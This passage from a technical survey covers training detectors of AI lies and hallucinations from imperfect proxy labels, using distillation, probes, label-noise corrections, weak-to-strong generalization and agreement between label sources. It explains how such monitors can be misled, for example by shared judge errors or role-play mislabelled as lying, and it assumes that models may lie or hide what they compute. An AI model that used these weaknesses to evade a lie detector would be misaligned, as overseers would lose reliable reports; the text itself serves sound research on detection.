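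Blurring probably also makes the teacher's labels wrong more often, which could explain the fall without involving shared information. Estimates of mutual information are also unreliable. Three estimators gave 1.35, 0.80 and 0.38 for the same pair of signals. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) notes that its proof covers only a simplified Gaussian model in which the teacher has a small weight. The proof shows that distillation helps when the inequality holds, but that distillation fails when the inequality doesn't hold has been seen only in experiments.

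### A perfect teacher with nothing to pass on

Feng and colleagues prove that a teacher can perform a task perfectly and still leave its student unchanged. The task is to write a string of T bits that are all the same. The student chooses each bit by a fair coin toss, so it succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), or 1 in 512 for ten bits. The teacher sees the student's finished string and recommends its last bit at every position. If the teacher used this information to write the string itself, it would repeat that bit throughout and always succeed.

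The student chooses each bit using only the earlier bits, which contain no information about the last one. Among all strings that begin the same way, the teacher recommends 1 in half of them and 0 in the other half. On average, the teacher recommends each value with probability one half. The student already chooses with those probabilities, so training changes nothing. As the strings get longer, the student's chance of success approaches zero, while the teacher still always succeeds.

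This extreme case is artificial, but the experiments with PAST show a milder version. Feng and colleagues trained a small language model on mathematics, with a copy of it as the teacher. The teacher already had a reference solution, and letting it also read the student's whole attempt raised the student's average score only from 42.8% to 43.4%. The student reached 48.4% when they also trained the teacher to turn failed attempts into correct ones while staying close to what the student would write.

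*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) borrows a practical rule from robotics that a teacher can safely use extra information if the student can reconstruct it from its own input. In one project, a driving program that saw the exact layout of the road taught another that had only a camera. This worked because most of the layout was visible in the camera image. Similarly, an X-ray classifier can learn from a report's description of a shadow on the lung because the shadow is visible in the X-ray. If the radiologist instead relied on a blood test whose result can't be inferred from the X-ray, the classifier can learn only how often patients with similar X-rays have pneumonia.

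### Labels from activations for a classifier of text

Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, use a language model's activations to train a classifier that reads only text. The classifier predicts the right answer to a multiple-choice question, which is much easier to check than a lie. Because they expect that a model may compute the right answer internally and still output the wrong one, their method, Probe-KD, takes its labels from a probe trained on the activations instead of from the model's answers.

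The teacher is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion weights. For each training question, Brown and Russell record its activations in all 28 layers at the last position of the text, which gives 100,352 numbers. In the main variant, a small neural network, the probe, learns to predict the correct answer from these numbers. They then freeze the probe and use its probabilities, at a temperature of 2, as soft labels for the student, DeBERTa-v3-base, a text classifier with 86 million weights. The student's loss gives the soft labels a weight of 0.7 and the correct answers a weight of 0.3. As printed, the loss does not multiply the soft-label term by the square of the temperature, so the soft labels would have only about a quarter of the influence their weight suggests.

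The probe did best relative to the teacher on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five possible answers each. Brown and Russell report accuracies of 52% for the probe and 45% for the teacher's own answers in their text, but 50.3% and 44.7% in their results table. The table below also covers two sets of school science questions (ARC) and a set of questions from 57 subjects (MMLU).

| | AQuA-RAT | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
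|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own answers | 44.7% | 89.7% | 96.6% | 71.4% |
| Probe on the teacher | 50.3% | 91.2% | 97.2% | 73.5% |
| Student: correct answers only | 29.3% | 52.3% | 73.5% | 31.8% |
| Student: soft labels from the teacher's answers | 26.6% | 50.9% | 74.4% | 24.5% |
| Student: soft labels from the probe | 29.4% | 50.1% | 75.1% | 30.7% |
| Student: soft labels from a probe trained without correct answers | 28.5% | 49.7% | 74.1% | 26.8% |

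Averaged over the four tests, the student trained on the probe's labels scored 2.2 points higher than the one trained on the teacher's answers. It scored slightly lower than a student given ordinary training on the correct answers, at 46.3% compared with 46.7%. In Brown and Russell's table, Probe-KD is behind ordinary training on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, although they claim that it matches or exceeds ordinary training on all four tests. Its lead of 0.1 points on AQuA-RAT means little, because results seem to vary by several points for no clear reason. The student trained on the teacher's answers scored 26.5% with 1,333 training questions, 21.5% with 1,667 and 26.6% with 2,000.

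In the main variant, both the probe and the student train on correct answers, so it also isn't proxy-label distillation in the strict sense. The variant in the last row comes closer because its probe learns without correct answers, from the requirement that exactly one choice per question be right, though the student's loss still includes correct answers. So the experiment shows that a probe can be a better source of labels than the model's own answers, but not how well a student would do if no correct answers were available.

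Like Xue and colleagues, Brown and Russell found that a more accurate teacher helped less than expected. Fine-tuning the large model on AQuA-RAT raised its accuracy to 52.3%, but a student trained on its answers reached 27.8%, and one trained on labels from a probe of its activations reached 28.7%. Both were less accurate than the student trained on labels from a probe of the original model. Students can also inherit a teacher's overconfidence. The original model had an average confidence of 74.5% and an accuracy of 44.7%. The student trained on its answers had an average confidence of 48% and an accuracy of 26.6%, while the student trained on the probe's labels had an average confidence of 35.5% and an accuracy of 29.4%.

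The gap between the probe's 50% and the student's 29% has a different cause from the 75% limit in the lie example. An algebra problem contains everything needed to solve it, and the teacher computes its activations from that same text, so the label signal contains no information that the text lacks. The student is either too small to do the algebra or has seen too few examples to learn how.

Lie detection can face both limits. While a model's weights stay fixed, its activations depend only on the text it has read and written, so a classifier with the complete text could in principle work out what a probe on those activations would report. In practice, the classifier would have to reproduce much of the model's computation, and another version of the model could have different activations for the same text. If the transcript leaves out part of what the model read, such as confidential instructions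 from the company that runs it, the classifier lacks some of the information that determines the activations.

### Labels from text for a reader of activations

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) work in the opposite direction, using labels from sampled text to train a classifier that reads activations. The classifier is meant to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. A model that is making up an answer will often give a different one each time, so they sample ten answers to a question and use a second model to group those with the same meaning. If a share pₖ of the answers falls in group k, the semantic entropy is −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. This is 0 if all ten answers mean "Paris", and 1.03 if five mean "Naples", three "Rome" and two "Berlin".

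Kossen and colleagues convert each entropy into a label, "high" or "low", and train a logistic regression probe to predict it from the model's activations for a single answer. Once trained, the probe needs no extra samples, whereas the original method generates ten. Across models and sets of questions, it predicted the label with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. It worked almost as well on activations from just before the model began to answer. Predicting a label derived from text using activations has an advantage over the reverse, because the activations determine the probabilities of the model's next word and so contain much of the information in the ten samples.

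The researchers also gave one model a passage containing the answer to each question. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimates fell too, although the probe had never trained on questions with such passages. Probes trained directly on whether answers were correct did about as well as the semantic entropy probes on familiar kinds of question, but on new kinds their AUROC was between 0.02 and 0.11 lower, depending on the model. The semantic entropy probes still detected hallucinations less well than the full method with ten samples. Their labels also miss confident mistakes, since a model that repeats the same false answer ten times has an entropy of zero. *SEReDeEP* (2025) builds on these probes to detect hallucinations in systems that answer from retrieved documents.

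Giving a classifier more access to the model, such as to its activations, raises the best performance it can achieve but doesn't reliably improve its results. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found this in a comparison of 16 hallucination detectors, ranging from black-box to white-box, on 17 datasets. The ranking of the detectors also changed with the task and the model.

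## Which label errors average out and which are learned

A classifier can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, or it can reproduce their mistakes, depending mostly on whether its input shows where the labels are wrong. As explained in the previous section, the best possible classifier gives each input the average proxy label of all cases with that input. If mistakes are random among those cases, they shift the average in a predictable way that the developer can correct. If the label source is usually wrong about cases with a certain feature, and the classifier can see that feature, the average is wrong too.

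### Errors that depend only on the true class

Let η(x) be the probability that a case with input x is truly positive, for example that a conversation with a given text contains a lie. With class-conditional noise, the label source marks a share a of lies as honest and a share b of honest conversations as lies, whatever the text. The conversations labelled "lie" are then the lies it labelled correctly plus the honest conversations it got wrong, so the probability of the label "lie" is

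η̃(x) = (1 − a) η(x) + b (1 − η(x)) = (1 − a − b) η(x) + b.

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, this is 0.6 η(x) + 0.1. A conversation that certainly contains a lie has a 70% chance of being labeled "lie", and one that is certainly honest has a 10% chance. If a conversation is equally likely to contain a lie or be honest, the chance is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4, so a classifier trained on these labels should use a cut-off of 0.4 instead of 0.5. The general formula for the cut-off is (1 − a + b)/2, which equals 0.5 when the two error rates are equal. A developer who kept the cut-off at 0.5 would classify as honest every conversation whose true probability of a lie is between 50% and 67%.

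Noise of this kind compresses the probabilities but keeps their order as long as a + b is less than 1, even if one of the two rates exceeds one half. For example, a label source that misses 60% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest conversations gives η̃(x) = 0.3 η(x) + 0.1. No conversation has more than a 40% chance of the label "lie", so a classifier with the usual cut-off of 0.5 would label every conversation honest. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 corrects this. At a + b = 1, lies and honest conversations get the label "lie" equally often, so a classifier can't learn to tell them apart from these labels.

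These formulas describe a classifier flexible enough to match the average label at every input, which a simple classifier may not be able to do. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work in which even mild noise, at the same rate for both classes, left linear classifiers little better than random guessing. A logistic regression probe is a linear classifier, so its developer can't assume that random label errors are harmless.

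### Correcting the loss

Moving the cut-off is enough if the classifier only has to give verdicts. Another option is to change the penalty during training so that the classifier learns the true probabilities. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace the penalty for each noisy label with a mixture of the penalties for both labels. Write L for the penalty if the conversation is a lie and H for the penalty if it is honest. The corrected penalties are

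- for the label "lie": [(1 − b) L − a H] / (1 − a − b),
- for the label "honest": [(1 − a) H − b L] / (1 − a − b).

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the corrected penalty is 1.5 L − 0.5 H when the label is "lie" and 1.17 H − 0.17 L when it is "honest". Suppose a conversation contains a lie and the classifier assigns a 0.8 probability to a lie. Under log loss, L is 0.22 and H is 1.61. The corrected penalty is then −0.47 if the label is "lie", which happens 70% of the time, and 1.84 if it is "honest". The average is 0.7 × (−0.47) + 0.3 × 1.84 = 0.22, the same penalty a correct label would give. The same holds for honest conversations, so with enough data the classifier trains as if the labels were correct.

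Patrini and colleagues extend this method to any number of classes and call it backward correction. It uses a table T of the probabilities that the label source turns one class into another, and computes the corrected penalties from the inverse of T. Their alternative, forward correction, keeps the penalty unchanged and converts the prediction. If the classifier estimates the probability of a lie as 0.8, the training program converts this to the probability of the label "lie", 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.58, and applies ordinary log loss to that number. The loss is smallest when the classifier's own estimate equals η(x). The developer removes the conversion step after training.

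Forward correction has a weaker guarantee than backward correction. Both ensure that the best classifier is the same as with correct labels, but only backward correction gives every other classifier the right average penalty. However, forward correction doesn't require inverting T and avoids the negative penalties in the example above. It also did better than backward correction in Patrini and colleagues' experiments on images and film reviews.

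### Finding the error rates

Both corrections need a and b. Checking a sample of the labels by hand is the direct way to find them, but researchers have also tried to estimate them from the noisy labels alone. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, use the fact that noise compresses the range of the probabilities. The highest value of η̃(x) is 1 − a if some conversations are certainly lies, and the lowest is b if others are certainly honest. The developer therefore trains a classifier on the noisy labels and estimates both rates from its highest and lowest scores. The paper recommends scoring fresh cases and using the 1st and 99th percentiles instead of the extremes, which a few outliers can distort.

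One of these conditions fails in the previous section's example. Of 100 conversations, 25 contained a lie with a trace in the text, and the other 75 all looked alike, though a third of them contained a lie. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the noisy probability is 0.7 for the 25 and 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.3 for the 75. The estimate of a is 0.3, which is correct. But no text is certain to be honest, so the estimate of b is 0.3 instead of 0.1. A developer who used these rates to recover the true probabilities would conclude that none of the 75 contained a lie, and that 25% of all the conversations did, when the real share is 50%.

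Menon and colleagues tested their method by flipping labels at random in standard datasets, with 100 repetitions at each noise level. When they flipped 20% of the positive labels and 40% of the negative ones in a spam e-mail dataset, the error rate was 10.8% with estimated noise rates, 10.3% with the true rates and 6.5% without noise. On handwritten digits, the same noise raised the error rate only from 3.6% to 4.1%. Patrini and colleagues found that estimating T was the main obstacle to nearly complete robustness. In most of these experiments, the researchers added the errors themselves and made them class-conditional by design. Such experiments test the corrections, but they can't show whether a real label source makes errors of this kind.

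### Why noisy labels cost more

Correcting for label noise doesn't restore the lost information. For example, conversations in one group might have a 20% chance of containing a lie and those in another a 60% chance, a difference of 40 percentage points. If the labels miss 30% of conversations with a lie (a = 0.3) and wrongly mark 10% of those without one (b = 0.1), the chances of the label "lie" are 22% and 46%, a difference of only 24 points. Sampling variation is about as large as before, so the difference is harder to detect.

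The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so to make up for a signal that is 0.6 times as strong, the developer needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels. Natarajan and colleagues prove a bound on the error of a classifier trained with corrected penalties, and it gives the same factor, because its main term is proportional to 1/(1 − a − b) and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. If the source mislabels 40% of each class, the developer needs 25 times as many labels, and at 45%, 100 times as many. Proxy labels are often cheap enough to collect in such numbers. A script can label another 100,000 X-ray reports at almost no cost, and if its errors were class-conditional, the extra labels would make up for a high error rate.

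### AUROC measured on noisy labels

Noise in the test labels makes a classifier look worse than it is. To calculate by how much, Menon and colleagues use a different pair of error rates: α, the share of cases labelled positive that are really negative, and β, the share of cases labelled negative that are really positive. If the errors are random within each class,

measured AUROC = (1 − α − β) × true AUROC + (α + β)/2.

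For example, let 20% of the labelled positives and 10% of the labelled negatives be wrong, and let the true AUROC be 0.90. The measured AUROC compares a random case labelled positive with a random case labelled negative. There are four possibilities:

| Labelled positive is really | Labelled negative is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the labelled positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.90 |
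| positive | positive | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.50 |
| negative | negative | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.50 |
| negative | positive | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.10 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the products gives 0.78, which matches the formula. Even a perfect classifier would score only 0.85 on these labels. A developer who knows α and β can reverse the calculation to recover the true AUROC, but the result is sensitive to errors in α and β. A developer who believed α + β was 0.2 instead of 0.3 would convert the measured 0.78 to a true AUROC of 0.85.

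The rates α and β depend on how common lies are, even when a and b stay the same. For example, suppose the label source has a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, and the classifier has a true AUROC of 0.90. If half of all conversations contain a lie, 12.5% of the "lie" labels and 25% of the "honest" labels are wrong, and the measured AUROC is 0.75. If only 5% contain a lie, 73% of the "lie" labels are wrong because honest conversations are so much more common. The measured AUROC is then 0.60, which makes the same classifier look nearly useless.

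With enough test cases, noisy labels can still be used to identify the classifier with the highest AUROC, because a higher true AUROC always gives a higher measured one. The formula relating true and measured balanced error (1 minus balanced accuracy) has the same form as the one for AUROC. To minimise balanced error, the developer can set the cut-off at the share of positive labels in the noisy data, without knowing the label error rates. Menon and colleagues prove that balanced error is essentially the only cut-off-based measure for which this works whatever the error rates.

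A low measured AUROC can also mean that the task is hard. In *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026), the researchers estimate the highest AUROC that any classifier could reach from the true probabilities of a sample of cases. With θ as the share of positives and η and η′ as the probabilities for two random cases, the limit is

1 − E[min{η(1 − η′), η′(1 − η)}] / (2θ(1 − θ)).

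In the example with 25 recognisable lies, the minimum is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 when both cases come from the 75 that look alike, which happens in 56% of pairs, and zero otherwise. Its average is 0.125, so the limit is 1 − 0.125/0.5 = 0.75, the same value the previous section found by counting pairs. With labels that have a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, even the best possible classifier would score only 0.66. The true probabilities are usually unknown, so Ushio and colleagues give a method for estimating them from distorted ones.

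### Co-training and independent mistakes

A label source makes class-conditional errors if, within each class, its mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's input. The standard argument for when this is true comes from *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998). The paper's task was to find course home pages on university websites. Each page has two views, the words on the page and the words in links to it. For example, a link to a professor's page may contain "my advisor", while the page itself may contain "research interests".

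Co-training starts with a few hand-labelled pages and trains one classifier on each view. In every round, each classifier labels the pages it is most confident about, and both learn from the enlarged set. Blum and Mitchell began with 12 labelled pages from a collection of 1,051 and ran 30 rounds, with each classifier adding one positive and three negative pages per round. They averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

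| Error rate | Page words | Link words | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labelled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| After co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

A classifier that called every page negative would have had a 22% error rate. The page classifier's final error rate was about half that of the link classifier, which had supplied many of its labels. Blum and Mitchell suggest that the link classifier gained less because links contain fewer words. Proxy-label distillation resembles the half of this exchange in which the link words supply the labels and the page words are the input.

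To explain why it can work, Blum and Mitchell assume that the views are conditionally independent given the class. Among course pages, the words on the page say nothing about the words in the links, and the same is true among the other pages. In symbols, with Z for the link words, X for the page words and Y for the class,

P(Z | X, Y) = P(Z | Y).

A rule that labels pages by their links uses only Z. Within a class, Z is independent of X, so the rule's error rate is the same whatever words are on the page, which is the definition of class-conditional noise.

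This makes even a poor rule useful. Suppose 20% of pages are course pages, and a rule flags the 10% of pages with "course" in a link, of which 80% are course pages. In every 100 pages, the rule misses 12 of the 20 course pages, so a = 0.6, and wrongly flags 2 of the 80 others, so b = 0.025. The sum is less than 1, and given enough pages, a classifier that uses the words on each page could learn to find the 12 that the rule missed.

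The diagram by Teng and colleagues assumes conditional independence, which fits lie detection less well than radiology. Blum and Mitchell call the assumption somewhat plausible for web pages, because different people write a page and the links to it. But they also take their theorem as a reason to doubt it, since the theorem implies that if the assumption held exactly, any rule slightly better than chance would be enough to learn the task from unlabelled pages. Nodet and colleagues point to later research that relaxes the assumption. Even in radiology it can't hold exactly, because a blurred image makes the radiologist's report less reliable and the image classifier can detect the blur.

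The classifier's input should contain the evidence for the target but not information about what causes the label source's errors. This is consistent with the previous section's finding that a teacher helps more when its features are also present in the student's input.

### Errors the classifier can predict

With instance-dependent noise, the error rates are functions of the input, and the earlier formula becomes

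η̃(x) = (1 − a(x) − b(x)) η(x) + b(x).

Some noise of this kind doesn't change the most accurate prediction for any input. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves that this holds if, at each input, the error rates for the two classes are equal and below one half. For example, suppose a label source is wrong about 5% of clear X-rays and 40% of blurred ones, whether or not the patient has pneumonia. A blurred X-ray with a 70% chance of pneumonia then has a 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% chance of being labeled "pneumonia", so "pneumonia" is still the more likely label.

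The ranking can still be wrong. A blurred X-ray with a 90% chance of pneumonia scores 0.58, while a clear one with a 60% chance scores 0.59, so the less likely case ranks higher. Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 doesn't reveal this problem, which matters to a developer who wants the most urgent scans at the top of a list. Menon and colleagues prove that the order is preserved under certain conditions, mainly that errors are most common for borderline cases and rarer for clear-cut ones. Blur breaks that condition because it affects easy and difficult diagnoses alike.

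High label error rates on some inputs also magnify small training failures. If the highest error rate for any input is 40%, and a classifier disagrees with the noisy labels 1 percentage point more often than the best possible classifier does, its error rate on the target can be up to 1/(1 − 2 × 0.4) = 5 percentage points higher.

These results require a(x) + b(x) to be below 1 for every input. Role-play can violate this condition in lie detection. For example, a dataset might have 100 conversations, of which 40 contain a lie, 50 are ordinary and honest, and 10 have the model speaking a character's false lines in a scene from a play that the user requested. The developer counts these 10 as honest because nobody is deceived. But a labelling script that compares the lines with the model's neutral answers finds a contradiction and labels all 10 "lie". Role-play is easy to recognise in the text,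 so the classifier learns to label it "lie".

It makes a great difference whether the 10 errors fall on role-play or at random on the 60 honest conversations. In both cases, the labels are 90% accurate. If the text otherwise shows clearly which conversations contain lies, a well-trained classifier gets these results:

| Where the 10 wrong labels fall | Agreement with the proxy labels | Accuracy on the target |
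|---|---|---|
| At random among honest conversations | 90% | 100% |
| On the role-play conversations | 100% | 90% |

The classifier that agrees perfectly with its labels is the worse of the two because it has learned to classify role-play as lying. More training data would only make it do so with more confidence. Loss correction with average error rates doesn't help either, because it treats every honest conversation as having a one-in-six chance of a wrong label, when the wrong labels are on all the role-play conversations and no others.

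A classifier can learn a labeling error that doesn't occur every time, because it learns the majority label in each group of cases it can tell apart. If the script wrongly flagged 60% of these honest role-play conversations as lies, the classifier would learn to label them as lies too. At 40%, most of the labels would be right and the errors would average out.

A developer who knows how often the labels are wrong can sometimes detect this copying. In the example, 20% of the "lie" labels are wrong and none of the "honest" labels are, so a perfect classifier would have a measured AUROC of 0.90 if the errors were random. The classifier that copies the role-play errors has a measured AUROC of 1.00, although its true AUROC is 0.92. With a large enough test set, a result above the limit for random errors shows that the classifier can predict some of the mistakes. A result below the limit doesn't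 rule this out, because a mediocre classifier can copy errors too.

Correcting instance-dependent noise requires estimates of the error rates for different kinds of case. In *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026) estimate these rates from a small set of cases that have both a noisy label and an expert-verified one. They use the large unverified set to estimate the probability that a case's noisy label is positive. They then set the cut-off for each input x to (1 − a(x) + b(x))/2, where a(x) is the probability that a true positive is labelled negative and b(x) is the probability that a true negative is labelled positive. A case gets a new label if its estimated probability is further from the cut-off than a safety margin. For the remaining cases, either experts check the most informative ones or the program draws labels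 at random according to their estimated probabilities. Zhu and colleagues applied the method to diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays and report better results than existing methods.

Their guarantees also require a(x) + b(x) to be below 1 everywhere, so they don't cover the role-play example. Verified labels could still reveal that problem if the sample included enough role-play conversations.

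### Weak-to-strong generalization

If random errors average out, a capable classifier could learn from a less capable labeller and outperform it. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with language models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a small model in place of a human supervisor, because they wanted to know how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained the small model on a task with correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels.

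They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak labeller) / (strong ceiling − weak labeller).

The strong ceiling is the large model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the labeller is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student recovers 15 of the 30 points between the labeller and the ceiling, so the PGR is 50%. A PGR of 0% means that the student is no better than its labeller. In the table above, the labels are 90% accurate and a classifier trained on correct labels would reach 100%. The student reaches 100% when the label errors are random, a PGR of 100%, but only 90% when the errors are on role-play, a PGR of 0%.

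Burns and colleagues found that students usually did better than their labellers but remained well below the ceiling. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model performed close to GPT-3.5, which was between the two in capability. This required an extra loss term that favoured confident predictions even when they contradicted the label. The students recovered much less of the gap between labeller and ceiling when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. These models are now old, but the measure and the set-up are still useful.

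The weak labeller in these experiments reads the same text as the student, so its mistakes are not random in the way that co-training requires. A student with enough data and capacity could learn to predict nearly all of them, and would then match its labeller and have a PGR near zero. The gain depends on the student learning the task before it learns the labeller's mistakes. This is plausible for a large model that has already learned most of what the task needs in earlier training. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their labellers' errors, but that students could overfit to the weak labels if trained too long.

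Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur gave a mathematical version of this argument in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). Let w(x) be the weak labeller's estimate of the true value η(x), and let s(x) be the student's estimate. The student picks whichever function it can learn that is closest to w in average squared distance. If the functions it can learn include η, and also include every weighted average of any two of them, then

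E[(s − η)²] ≤ E[(w − η)²] − E[(s − w)²].

The student's squared error is lower than the labeller's by at least the squared difference between their predictions. If the labeller's error is 0.10 and the difference is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. A student that can represent the truth but not the labeller's mistakes improves on its labels. If it can also represent the mistakes, it reproduces the labels exactly, so the difference is zero and the guaranteed improvement is zero.

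The conditions fit a student that trains only a final linear layer on fixed features better than one that adjusts all its weights. The inequality also compares the student and labeller on data like the training data, and a change in the data can remove the advantage. Measuring the PGR requires correct labels both to score the student and to train the model that sets the ceiling.

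## Combining several imperfect label sources

To correct for label noise, a developer needs to know how often the label source is wrong. With several sources, the developer can estimate this by comparing them. If two sources make unrelated mistakes, how often they agree depends only on how accurate they are. The developer can therefore estimate accuracy without any trusted labels, but the estimates can be badly wrong when the sources share mistakes.

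### Data programming

*Data Programming* uses this idea to build training sets. Each of the user's short labelling programs, or rules, votes for one class, votes for the other or abstains. To find sentences stating that a gene causes a disease, one rule might look up the pair in a database and another might search for the word "causes". The method then has four steps:

1. Apply every rule to every unlabelled case.
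2. Estimate how often each rule votes and how often its votes are right, by finding the rates that make the observed votes most probable.
3. Convert the votes on each case into a probability for each class.
4. Train a classifier on the cases, with these probabilities as soft labels.

The third step gives more weight to the more accurate rules. Suppose three rules label conversations as lies or honest, with accuracies of 80%, 75% and 70%, and half of all conversations contain a lie. The odds that each rule is right are 4, 3 and 2.33 to 1. If the first two vote "lie" and the third votes "honest", the odds of a lie are 4 × 3 / 2.33 = 5.1 to 1, a probability of 84%.

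*Data Programming* tested the method on three sets of sentences from news articles and genetics papers. The method raised the F1 score by a little over 2 points on average compared with taking the label from the first rule that applied. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) with recall (the share of positive cases that the classifier flags). The share of cases that received more than one vote was 1.4% in the news task, which had 40 rules, and 26.7% in a genetics task with 146 rules.

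*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned the method into a general system. In its user study, experts built models 2.8 times faster by writing labelling rules than by labelling data by hand, and their models performed 45.5% better on average than models trained on seven hours of hand labelling.

*Data Programming* also proves that, under two main conditions, the classifier's error shrinks as quickly with more unlabelled cases as it would with more hand-labelled ones. First, the votes must follow the assumed statistical model, which in its simplest version means that the rules make independent errors. Second, the input must contain no information about the class beyond what the votes provide. The second condition is strange for proxy-label distillation, because it implies that the classifier could never outperform the best combination of the votes.

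### Accuracy from agreement

The second step usually requires a slow numerical search. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, show that three sources are enough for a direct solution. Write +1 for "lie" and −1 for "honest", let Y be the truth, and let vᵢ be the vote of source i. The product vᵢY is +1 when the source is right and −1 when it is wrong. Its average is the source's strength,

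aᵢ = 2 × accuracy − 1,

which is 0 for random guesses and 1 for a perfect source. Since Y² = 1, the product of two votes vᵢvⱼ equals (vᵢY)(vⱼY). If the sources' errors are independent given the truth, and each source is equally accurate on lies and honest conversations, the average of this product is the product of the two averages:

E[vᵢvⱼ] = aᵢaⱼ.

The left side is the share of cases where the two sources agree minus the share where they disagree, so it doesn't require the truth. Three sources give three such equations, and solving them for the first source gives

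a₁² = E[v₁v₂] × E[v₁v₃] / E[v₂v₃].

Suppose the first two sources are language models that judge the transcript, and the third is a check of the model's beliefs. Their accuracies of 80%, 75% and 70% correspond to strengths of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The developer doesn't know these numbers but can observe the following:

| Pair | Agreement | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| First judge and second judge | 65% | 0.30 |
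| First judge and belief check | 62% | 0.24 |
| Second judge and belief check | 60% | 0.20 |

The first judge's strength is √(0.30 × 0.24 / 0.20) = 0.6, which gives the correct accuracy of 80%. The same calculation recovers 75% and 70% for the other two. Two sources wouldn't be enough, because a product of 0.30 could also come from one perfect source and one that is 65% accurate. Even with three, reversing every vote leaves the products unchanged, so the developer has to assume that the sources are better than chance on average.

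### Shared errors look like confirmation

Now suppose the two judges tend to make the same mistakes. They are still 80% and 75% accurate, but they are both wrong in 15% of conversations instead of 5%. They therefore agree in 85% of conversations, and the average product of their votes rises from 0.30 to 0.70. The belief check's errors are still unrelated to theirs, so the other two products stay the same. The equations now give these results:

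| Source | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| Second judge | 75% | 75% | 88% |
| Belief check | 70% | 70% | 63% |

When the two judges make the same error, their agreement is mistaken for evidence that they are right. As a result, the accuracy of the belief check, the only source that could expose those errors, is underestimated. These wrong estimates also distort the training labels. In about a third of conversations, the two judges agree and the belief check disagrees. The combined label, based on the estimated accuracies, gives the judges a 99% chance of being right in these cases, but they are right in only 67% of them.

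The three estimates fit the observed agreement exactly, so the problem can't be detected from the votes. Adding a fourth source can reveal that some sources share errors, but not which ones. Suppose the developer adds another independent source that is 70% accurate and agrees with the belief check in 58% of cases, an average product of 0.16. If the judges really were 96% and 88% accurate, the other two sources were 63% accurate, and all four made independent errors, the expected product would be only 0.07. Either the judges share errors, or the judges are excellent and the two weaker sources share errors. Both explanations reproduce all six pairwise agreement rates. If lies and honest conversations are equally common, both also predict the same frequency for any given combination of four votes, so no number of unlabelled conversations can distinguish between them.

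The developer needs outside knowledge to choose. *Data Programming* lets users declare which rules are related, for example that two are near-duplicates or that one corrects another's mistakes. This raised F1 by 2.3 points on a task of finding disease names in text, but users can only declare the relationships they know about.

### Diagnostic tests without a gold standard

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a new test without a gold standard, a reference test accurate enough to count as the truth. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, give the new test and a second imperfect test to people from two populations with different rates of the disease. Each population provides three independent numbers, because the proportions of the four possible pairs of results must add up to 1. The resulting six numbers are enough to solve for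 six unknowns, which are each test's false-positive and false-negative rates and the share of each population that has the disease. Unlike the three-source formula, this method allows a test to have different error rates on sick and healthy people. It assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations and that the two tests make errors independently of each other.

Hui and Walter applied the method to two tuberculosis tests, using data from a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. The tests had missed similar shares, 3.0% and 3.3%, among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by a bacterial culture. Hui and Walter consider independent errors reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. However,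 both of their tests were skin tests, and a patient whose skin reacts weakly might test negative on both. The culture results suggest that this had little effect on the estimates of missed cases, but they can't be used to check the false-positive rates.

Later researchers often add terms for shared errors when they have a biological reason to expect them. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* does this for two of its four tests on sheep and goats, because both measure the same biological process. Without such a reason, researchers often first fit a model that assumes independent errors, then look for pairs of tests that agree more than it predicts.

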